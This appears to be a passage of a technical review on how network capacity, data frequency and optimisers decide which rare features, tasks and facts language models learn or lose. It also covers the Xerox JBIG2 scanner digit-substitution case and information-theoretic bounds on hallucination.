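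Rarity was not necessary for a loss, however. When all 10,000 features were equally frequent, a network that was too narrow still represented some of them well and dropped the others entirely. Guo and colleagues found that the width needed to represent everything grows roughly as

m* ~ E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of features present at once. With 50 of 10,000 features present, the formula gives about 265, multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. Doubling the list to 20,000 features while keeping 50 present at a time raises the required width by only 13%. A long list of rare features therefore takes little extra room in the activations, provided that few of them occur together.

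### Whether rare features bear more interference

A network can represent a feature that is still hard to read because other features interfere with it. In their survey of research on rare knowledge, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that low-frequency features bear a disproportionate share of this interference. They cite *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, for which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions.

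Liu and colleagues varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. With strong weight decay, the networks represented little more than the most frequent features, about one per dimension. When the researchers reversed the setting so that training pushed every feature's direction towards length one, networks of the same size represented all 1,000 features, so the training method determined whether the rare features disappeared. Even in the networks that represented every feature, frequent features overlapped almost as little as geometry allows, while rarer ones overlapped more. In some of these networks, the rarer features' directions almost coincided. The survey's claim therefore holds for toy networks.

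The evidence from actual language models is weaker. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four model families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, and treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Every token had its own direction, and the average overlap shrank as models got wider, as the theory predicts. But an average over all pairs does not show that rare tokens overlap more than common ones. They estimate that a model of width m has room for about m²/2 nearly perpendicular directions. At a width of 4,096 that is more than eight million, far more than the number of tokens in any of these vocabularies. Rare tokens therefore need not be crowded together, though a model may also represent many concepts that have no token of their own.

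Interference can even help when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a toy network to reconstruct a record of which words appeared in a passage. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding grammatical words such as prepositions. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members appeared too rarely to get nearly independent dimensions. The network recovered almost nothing when given "Beatles" alone, but with whole passages it accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word appeared, because related words added to its signal. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles".

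This kind of recovery works for a rare word in its usual context. A mention of the Beatles in an unrelated passage would probably be lost. Readers most need a warning when nothing else in the text suggests danger, and such a warning would probably be lost too.

### Ranking features by task frequency and strength

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied rare tasks instead of rare inputs. They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each of which asks for certain weighted sums of the input numbers. Task k makes up a share πₖ of the training examples and depends on its own set of features. Feature j of task k has a strength λₖ,ⱼ, the amount of variation in the correct answers that it accounts for. All the tasks share one hidden layer of width N, and each has its own linear readout from that layer. The training loss is

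L = Σₖ πₖ ℓₖ,

where ℓₖ is the average squared error on task k. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

uₖ,ⱼ = πₖ λₖ,ⱼ.

The proof relies on the tasks using separate, perpendicular features. Each feature takes up exactly one dimension, and keeping it removes an error of λₖ,ⱼ from a share πₖ of the examples. A feature's priority is therefore its frequency times its value, much as it was for the office assistant's access codes. The remaining error on a task is the sum of the strengths of its missing features.

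Suppose there are two tasks, one with 95% of the examples and the other with 5%. In both, the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

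A network of width four captures about 87% of the variation in the common task and none of the variation in the rare one. Adding a fifth dimension lets it capture 61% of the variation in the rare task. Using that dimension for the common task instead would only have raised the variation captured there from 87% to 89%.

The network leaves out the rare task's main feature by a small margin. If the task's share of the examples rose from 5% to 6%, that feature would displace the common task's fourth feature, even if the network stayed at width four. Weighting errors on the rare task by 1.2 would have the same effect.

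The trained networks followed the predicted order closely. Wider networks mainly improved on the rarer tasks, and training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not get the networks to learn the tasks they had left out. Further experiments varied the tasks' complexity, meaning the number of features their answers depended on. A task that spreads its signal over many weak features is also at a disadvantage, as a rare task is, and the networks sometimes learned a feature of a rarer task before the weaker features of a more common one.

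### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The theorem describes the best possible network, but training also has to reach it. Each update moves the weights along the gradient, the direction that changes the error on the current batch of examples fastest. Updates for one task can undo what the network has just learned about another, and this is gradient interference. Huang and colleagues show that the common tasks' pull on the hidden layer has an upper limit:

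‖G‖ ≤ 2√(u₁ δ).

Here ‖G‖ is the size of the gradient from the common tasks, u₁ is the highest utility among their features, and δ is the part of their signal, weighted by frequency, that the network has not yet captured. In a wide network, δ becomes small, so the common tasks no longer change the weights much and progress on a rare task can accumulate. The common tasks always have errors left to reduce in a narrow network, and their updates keep overwriting that progress.

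The simplest case has one hidden unit and two tasks, one common and one rare. After an update on the rare task, the unit is slightly aligned with that task. The next G updates on the common task multiply this alignment by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, about 14% of the alignment remains after 100 common updates.

To separate forgetting from a shortage of examples, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a fixed number of steps, then reintroduced it in one concentrated batch with enough examples to keep its overall frequency the same. At the longest gap, 1,280 steps, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in the batch came from the rare task. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost almost all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced what every network had learned by the end of training, and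 the reduction was much larger in narrow networks.

### Injected tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from four million to four billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text. Both tasks used 100 random tokens, each assigned a different number from 0 to 99 that was hidden from the model. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a label for whether the first had the smaller number. In the addition task, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing, so memorising the training examples was not enough.

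The frequency of a task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the low-frequency versions. With roughly 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes did nearly equally well on the task when they had the same general language-modelling loss. At one example per batch, their results differed even at the same general loss, and the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another. Even that frequency adds up to about 50,000 examples over the whole run, so these tasks are rare compared with the surrounding text but not in absolute number.

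Spacing mattered here too, as the models learned the comparison task less well when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch, even though the total was the same. The researchers also tested whether updates from ordinary text disturbed the task. They compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would best improve the comparison task, on a scale where 1 means that the two point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore repeatedly moved the smaller model at random along the task's direction, while in the larger model ordinary text and the task hardly affected each other. The researchers measured only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the task, so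 the result does not show how much interference there was elsewhere.

The smaller models also had weaker traces of the hidden number order in their activations, which suggests that they had not learned the order, rather than learned it and failed to use it. However, the search covered only the 50 directions in which the activations varied most, so it could have missed a faint trace. The experiment varied only how often the tasks appeared, and mistakes on either task had no consequences, so the results cannot show how a model treats a rare task on which a mistake would be serious.

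### Why rarity helps in one model and hurts in the other

The 2022 toy model seems to show that sparse features survive more easily, and the 2026 regression model that rare tasks are lost first. Much of this conflict arises because the teams changed different things. Elhage and colleagues usually made all the features sparser together, which reduces collisions without putting any feature at a disadvantage, while Huang and colleagues made some tasks rarer than others. When Elhage and colleagues made just one of the features in the pentagon sparser, their network dropped it as well.

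The two networks also differ in how much room a rare feature takes up. In the toy model, such a feature is absent from most inputs and uses the hidden layer only when it appears. In the regression model, every input contains values for the features of all 32 tasks, and the hidden layer must carry them before the readout for one task selects what it needs. A rare task's feature therefore occupies a full dimension all the time. The regression network also has no ReLU, so it cannot save room through superposition. Language models have nonlinear layers, and the context often indicates which task they face, so they can probably share room better than the theorem allows. The OLMo results suggest that this advantage does not remove the competition for room.

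Elhage and colleagues' training loss gives each feature a separate importance multiplier, so the network can still represent a rare feature if its importance is high enough. Huang and colleagues' loss has no such multiplier. Their λ measures how much of the answer's variation a feature explains, not how much harm losing the feature would cause.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A loss that counts all errors equally tends to give cleaner directions only to the frequent features. Adding examples of a rare task raises its πₖ, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be more efficient than training a larger model.

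## Invented biographies mixed into web text

Huang and colleagues hid artificial tasks in ordinary text to test whether a model learns a rare rule, but researchers testing whether it stores rare facts use invented people. Real people make a poor test because a model can often guess facts about them. Asked where Giovanni Rossi was born, it may answer "Italy" without having stored anything about him. For an invented person, a program can draw the birth city at random from a list of 200. The name then gives no clue, so a model can answer reliably only by storing the city. Researchers can also calculate the amount stored from the length of the list, as log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

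Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million invented people. Each had a random birth date, birth city, university, main subject of study, employer and pronoun, which together carry 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models only on short biographies containing these details, then used each model's remaining errors to calculate how many bits it must have stored. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) also uses this method, with 33.39 bits per person, and counts an attribute as recalled only if the model gives it exactly in at least four of five sentence templates.

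### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with one million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each had appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate from 2024, in which Lu and colleagues calculated that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

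Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of invented biographies. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how much a trained model had stored about a string by how many bits a lossless code saved when it used the model's predictions. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no data.

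The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to store. Random strings always appear in the same form, while a biography's facts appear in many different sentences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and got only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. They suggest that a model at capacity has to share information between passages, which pushes it towards learning general patterns.

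### Web text and biographies in one model

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines which facts a model stores when other text competes for the same weights, which a capacity figure does not show. The researchers mixed invented biographies, called SynBio, into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Each biography gave a person five random attributes, and the program shuffled its sentences and chose new wordings every time it came up in training. The models used the Pythia design and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model by giving it the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it continued with the right city.

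With the share of biographies in the training text fixed, small models recalled almost nothing from the biographies, but above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. When the share of biographies was larger, this jump happened at a smaller model size.

A similar jump appeared when the researchers fixed the model size and varied the share of biographies in the training text. The table gives the results for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 different biographies. Each figure is the average of three runs, and guessing would score 0.44%.

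| Share of biographies in the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies mixed into web text, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the training mix, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, though those runs were much shorter and used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies respectively.

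The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store the biographies. The five attributes of 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold 140 million. It was also trained on them often enough to learn them. Three runs each included every biography about 400 times and differed only in how much web text was mixed in. The model recalled 87% of the facts when biographies made up 80% of the text, but recall fell to 40% when their share was 40%, and to 0.5% when it was 20%.

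Longer training did not help when biographies made up only 20% of the training mix. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on this mix for 16 times the usual length, until it had seen each biography roughly 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where models had nothing else to learn, 1,000 exposures were enough to reach full capacity.

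The models below the threshold had apparently stored almost nothing about individual people, rather than storing facts they couldn't retrieve. They did no better than guessing even though the test sentences had the same wording as the training text. The prediction loss on the biographies, which would reflect partial knowledge, showed the same sudden change.

The pattern extends beyond facts. Gu and colleagues inserted worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points, and the models again went abruptly from failure to success once they were large enough or the examples made up enough of the training data. One model solved 60% of the test problems after seeing fewer than 5% of all possible problems, so it had learned a procedure instead of a list of answers.

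### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues compare a well-trained model to a knapsack packed for the greatest total value. Each bit of capacity goes where it lowers the average loss most. If r is the share of biographies in the text and p is the frequency of each fact within them, storing one more bit about a person lowers the loss by rp. All the facts are equally frequent, so storing the last one lowers the loss as much per bit as storing the first.

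Web text has diminishing returns. The first bits capture grammar and common phrases, and later bits capture increasingly unusual patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α, where A and α are constants, one more bit lowers the total loss by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1). The biographies are therefore worth storing only if

rp > (1 − r)αA / M^(α+1).

In a small model, the right-hand side is larger than rp, so web text gets all the capacity. As the model grows, the right-hand side eventually falls below rp. All the facts cross this threshold together, and any further capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored every one. A gradual increase in size or share can therefore produce a sudden jump in recall.

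The argument also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model of size M can learn a fact should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The loss on FineWeb-Edu gave α ≈ 0.283, so the exponent should be about 1.28. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that made up 1% of the text, divided into 100 groups with very different frequencies, and measured an exponent of 1.15. With that exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

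The knapsack argument describes the best use of a limited capacity, but training could fail for other reasons. Huang and colleagues found that updates from common tasks can overwrite what a model has learned about a rare task between its appearances, and these gaps are longer when the task makes up less of the data. An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that surrounding text can also do harm without taking up much storage. They filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The models could learn almost nothing about these people, yet at 100 exposures they stored 20 times less about the people in the remaining eighth than they did without the filler. At 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less. When the filler repeated the same 1,000 people instead, it did no harm.

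Longer training repaired most of the damage there, but it did not help Gu and colleagues' model at a 20% share. This difference favours the knapsack explanation but does not rule out overwriting, because the two experiments used different text and models.

### Learning in order of frequency

The sudden jump depends on all the facts being equally frequent. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a few invented people appear often and many appear rarely. Small models learned only the most common people, and larger models learned progressively rarer ones. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat, dropped sharply at a critical size and then flattened out again.

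Their theory is a version of the rate-distortion problem. A model with capacity C divides its bits among the facts so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Dᵢ(mᵢ), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ C,

where pᵢ is the frequency of fact i, mᵢ is the number of bits it gets, and Dᵢ is the error that remains. As in the ranking of features by narrow networks, errors count in proportion to frequency, so below some frequency a fact gets essentially no bits.

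A fact can appear hundreds of times and still fall below the cutoff for a small model. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data.

### Keeping fewer biographies, or shorter ones

Developers could raise the share of biographies, but this leaves less room for other text. When Gu and colleagues raised the share to 30% for a 410-million-parameter model, average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell by 2.1 points, and the model still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. They then tried two ways to make each fact appear more often without raising the total share of biographies.

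One approach was to discard some of the biographies at random and repeat the rest more often. The table shows the results at a 20% share, scored against the facts about all 1.28 million people.

| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Discarding 560,000 people raised recall from almost nothing to about 40%, but it lost all information about those people. They were chosen at random because nobody in the data mattered more than anybody else. With real data, a developer who knew which entries were most important could keep those. The benchmark average was also about half a point lower than with the full set, and about one point lower than with no biographies.

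The other remedy was to restate facts compactly. Gu and colleagues tested this with the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, each with ten paraphrases. They added short records containing only a name, birth date and occupation, and made fewer passes through the longer texts to keep the total share at 10%. When the records amounted to 10% of the original biography text, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many.

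These gains are for birth dates, the only facts tested. The records leave out everything else in the paragraph, such as a scientist's discoveries or an actor's roles, and the model sees the full text less often. Two versions of the same facts may also compete for a model's limited capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) found this competition between biographies and question-answer pairs in an experiment with 15,000 invented people, and the less ambiguous format got more of the capacity.

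Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss without discarding any text by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article. With the token, the filler text halved the amount stored at 100 exposures, rather than reducing it by a factor of 20. The models learned which marker signalled useful text without explicit instruction. However, the method works only if the valuable facts come from sources that a label can distinguish.

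### The effect of the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a whole matrix of weights together. It breaks the gradient G into perpendicular directions, each with a strength sᵢ, and sets all the strengths to 1:

G = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ becomes Σ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

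Frequent facts tend to produce the strongest directions. By equalising the strengths, Muon gives rare facts updates of about the same size.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared the two optimisers by training a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others in the training data. Both optimisers gave nearly perfect results on people who appeared often, but the model learned about the rare people faster and did substantially better on them with Muon. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the part of attention that passes information on, which other researchers have identified as the main stores of facts.

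The model's size and data were the same in both cases, so capacity alone does not decide which facts a model loses. Adam did badly on rare people even though the model probably had ample capacity for them. At about 48 bits each, 200,000 people amount to roughly ten million bits, about 3% of what 160 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether Muon would help in a model that is already full. Wang and colleagues prove that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well in a simple one-layer memory, but their proof assumes that every fact has its own perpendicular direction, so facts never have to share space. Gu and colleagues found the same trends when they varied the batch size and learning rate, but they did not test whether another optimiser would change their thresholds.

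### From large shares to real training text

Thresholds of 25% to 40% are far above Wikipedia's share of real training text. Gu and colleagues point out that more than 95% of the tokens in OLMo2's training data come from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. But the theory depends on how often each fact appears, and a source's share only partly determines that. SynBio contained so many people that each one was rare even when the biographies filled a large part of the text. In the experiment with groups of different frequencies, models learned the more common people even though all the biographies together made up only 1% of the text.

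The thresholds can be roughly extrapolated to a larger model. A SynBio biography is about 100 tokens long. At a 40% share, where the 410-million-parameter model succeeded, each of the 1.28 million people appeared about once every 320 million tokens. Over the four trillion tokens used to train the smallest OLMo2 model, each person would appear about 12,500 times. Applying the measured exponent of 1.15 lowers the requirement to roughly 500 appearances for a model with seven billion parameters. A famous person's birth date probably appears more often than that, since many websites repeat it, while an obscure person's may appear on only a few pages.

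The true number could be quite different, because the calculation extends a trend from small models and assumes that the facts have nothing in common with the rest of the text. Real facts are often partly predictable from other facts, so they take less capacity to store. They also vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold, which would make the jump less sudden in real datasets.

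They looked for such thresholds in finished models using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about well-known and obscure subjects. They used views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for its frequency in the training text. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law in model size. Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff in models they trained on FineWeb-Edu.

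The trend is too loose to support precise conclusions about any one model. Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the size of GPT-4 from its answers, and their 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. Page views are also only a proxy for frequency. PopQA tests models with questions instead of the wording of the training text, so some of the wrong answers may concern facts that the models had stored but failed to produce.

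## A scanner and a fact memory that fill gaps with plausible errors

A language model that has not stored a fact usually writes something in its place. Pan and colleagues trained small models that wrote grammatical biographies with wrong details for people who appeared too rarely in the training data. Office scanners made the same kind of error in 2013, and the mechanism is easier to see there.

That July, the computer scientist David Kriesel came across wrong numbers in a construction plan that a company had scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre. Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the scan gave one room's floor area as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14. Text recognition was off, so the machine was treating the page only as a picture, yet it had replaced entire numbers with different, clearly legible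 ones. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed only because the figures in such tables normally rise from row to row.

The machines saved their scans with JBIG2, a format for compressed black-and-white images. A JBIG2 encoder can cut a page into patches about the size of a letter and group the patches that look alike. It stores one patch from each group, and for the others it stores only a position and a reference to that patch. For a page with 300 sixes, it then stores only one picture of a six. In the lossless version of this method, the encoder also stores the difference between each original patch and the one that replaces it. Kriesel could not see Xerox's code, but he concluded that the machines left this step out.

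If the encoder groups a 6 with the 8s, an 8 replaces it in the scan. The 8 looks sharp because it is a copy of a real 8 from elsewhere on the page. In a later post, *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, Kriesel pointed to digits that seemed identical pixel by pixel. The test page had been printed and scanned, which leaves small flaws on every digit, so identical digits would be very unlikely without copying.

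The encoder measured similarity by pixels, which did not ensure that the architect got the right number. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point type is only about 14 pixels tall, and closing the gap that separates a 6 from an 8 changes just a few pixels. A smudge could change more and still leave the 6 readable. *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard*, a paper written while the format was being prepared, promised compression up to eight times better than existing standards with "imperceptible loss of quality". Readers of Kriesel's scans could not notice the changed digits without checking the original.

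A visible loss would have done less harm, because someone who sees an illegible digit knows to scan the page again. In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel describes a reader who switched a machine from "normal" quality to a higher setting. The scans became harder to read and some characters were illegible, but far fewer digits were wrong.

Xerox designed the "normal" setting to produce small files. In a statement, it quoted a notice in the machine's settings warning that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". In *Update on Scanning Issue* (2013), Xerox vice president Rick Dastin explained that the mode was useful for large stores of low-quality images and for slow network connections. On 7 August he said the factory settings were safe. Two days later Kriesel reproduced the errors at those settings, and on 11 August Dastin acknowledged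 a software bug that affected even the highest quality setting. Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) lists updates released between 22 August and 10 October. Kriesel tested one before its release and found it removed pattern matching completely. By his account, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

The updates could not repair old scans, because a file that holds only a reference to an 8 has no trace of the original 6. German federal scanning rules prohibited compression by pattern matching from March 2015, including the version that stores the differences, according to the PDF Association.

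This loss happened because the encoder's measure of error ignored what the digits meant. Rarity did not cause it, since sixes are about as common as eights. The encoder could have avoided the loss by storing the differences in a somewhat larger file.

### The memory needed to tell facts from non-facts

A store of facts can fail in a similar way, by treating a false statement as true. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory it takes to prevent this. They start with a huge set of plausible statements, of which a small number n, chosen at random, are true. The model is trained on all the true statements, and every other statement counts as false. Given any statement, it must then output a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is true.

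The memory budget B is the number of bits that the model's weights hold about which statements are true. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores among true statements and μ_N the distribution among false ones. Guo and Li prove that, as true statements become a vanishing share of the plausible ones, the smallest possible budget per fact is

B/n = min KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N).

The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the average errors on true and false statements within chosen limits. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that the information bottleneck applies to predictions. Here it is the average of log₂ [μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)] over the scores x of true statements.

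The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the scores typical of true statements become rarer among false ones. If every true statement gets a score that only one false statement in eight gets, the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

The simplest case is a filter, which answers only "yes" or "no". Databases use filters to check quickly whether they might hold a record. If a filter accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones, the formula gives log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. A filter that accepts 1% of false statements needs 6.6 bits per fact, and one that accepts one in a million needs 19.9.

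A counting argument gives the same result. Imagine a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts any given statement with probability ε. A rule accepts all n facts with probability εⁿ, so finding one that does means searching about (1/ε)ⁿ rules. Storing that rule's number takes about n log₂(1/ε) bits. The rule still accepts a fraction ε of the false statements, because the search tested rules only on the facts.

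Suppose a model has to recognise 10,000 valid ID numbers among the ten trillion possible numbers with 13 digits.

| Share of false numbers accepted | Bits per valid number | False numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 10 million |
| None | 31.3 | 0 |

The last row shows how many bits per number an exact list needs. That figure would grow without limit as the ID numbers got longer, but with a 1% error rate it would stay at 6.6.

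The model can also reduce false acceptances by rejecting some true statements. At 6.6 bits per fact, a filter that rejects 10% of the facts can lower the share of false statements it accepts from 1% to about 0.4%. But in the theorem's limit, no finite number of bits per fact reduces this share to zero unless the filter rejects everything.

### Why doubt is not the best use of a small memory

Guo and Li show how a model with too little memory can best score statements under log loss, the usual penalty in training, which is −ln x for a true statement with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. The best solution gives all true statements the same high score, gives exactly that score to a share q of the false statements, and gives the rest zero, even though graded scores would let the model express doubt instead. The available memory alone determines q, since the model needs log₂(1/q) bits per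 fact.

A calculation with 3.3 bits per fact that weights the average losses on true and false statements equally shows why. The model can give a score of 0.91 to every fact and to one in ten false statements, and 0 to all other statements. The two average losses then add up to 0.34.

Alternatively, the model can use the same memory to recognise only half the facts. It then mistakes only one false statement in 400 for one of those facts, but it cannot tell the forgotten facts from the remaining false statements. The best score it can give that mixture is 0.33, and the total loss rises to 0.97. A model with no memory would score every statement 0.5 and have a loss of 1.39. Forgetting raises the loss more than false acceptances do because it leaves the model unsure about almost every statement, while false acceptances affect only a tenth of the false ones.

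Raising the acceptance threshold cannot remove these errors, because the accepted falsehoods have the same score as the facts. Similarly, an 8 that the scanner copied in by mistake looks the same as a real one.

However, the high score depends on how much weight the facts get in training. In the ID example, 10,000 valid numbers share a score with a trillion false ones, which are a tenth of all the false numbers. If training drew numbers at random from the whole set, the best score for this group would be about one in 100 million. The result therefore predicts confident errors when true statements get much more weight in training than their share of all plausible statements, as they probably do in ordinary text.

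### Random strings, book numbers and family trees

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as true. Each training step used all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones. After training, some false strings scored in the same high range as the true ones. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the errors the networks made. In one run this minimum was 1.6 bits per fact. At that value, the theory predicts that a third of false strings get the same score as the true ones.

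Weighting errors on true strings more heavily made the networks recognise those strings more reliably but also accept many more false ones. With a low weight, the scores of true and false strings spread out instead of gathering at the predicted points. The fit was also worse when true strings made up 30% of all possible strings, with a divergence at least 40% above the minimum.

In a second experiment, Guo and Li added a small set of weights to Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, and trained only those weights to recognise 10,000 random ID numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. False entries again gathered at the same high scores as true ones, and the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum.

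The model's earlier training made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve this result. That training could help little on the ISBN test, because the false numbers had real prefixes and correct check digits. Guo and Li removed only the 10,000 chosen ISBNs from the false set, so some of the "false" numbers may belong to real books.

In these experiments the models were given labelled falsehoods and classified each string, whereas a language model normally learns by predicting text. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, where they trained transformers to predict the next token in three-token statements equivalent to "Alice, father, Bob". Some facts followed from others by rules, such as the rule that the mother of someone's father is that person's grandmother. The researchers used the probability of the last token as the model's confidence,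 set the threshold just low enough to accept every fact, and counted the false statements that also passed.

At a fixed model size, models accepted more false statements when the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400, even though the number of facts in training stayed the same. Larger models accepted fewer. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that rules and facts compete for the same limited number of bits. With 100,000 bits for 10,000 facts, a model could keep false acceptances to about 0.1%. If the rules took up a third of those bits, the best possible rate would be about 1%. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it did not measure how many bits went to rules and how many to facts.

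### Errors from missing evidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute false statements to a lack of evidence rather than a lack of memory. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from its training text. They show that a model whose probabilities match its training data must produce some false statements about such facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They add that most benchmarks reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

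More memory would not supply the missing evidence, but a model could avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know. Guo and Li's result shows that doing this in the right places also takes memory, because the model has to recognise which facts it has seen.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, put both causes into one formula. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers, and the model sees the answers to M of them but can store only B bits. Its error rate is at least

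(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate that rate-distortion theory allows with r bits per fact. The first term covers facts that the model was trained on but could not store fully, and the second covers facts that were not in its training data. The table gives the calculated value of each term and their total for 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits.

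| Facts seen | Error on seen facts | Errors from limited memory | Errors from unseen facts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 6.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 78.7% | 31.5% | 54.0% | 85.5% |

Training on more facts slightly improves the total but makes the model much less reliable on each fact it has seen. A developer who looked only at the total would miss the drop in reliability.

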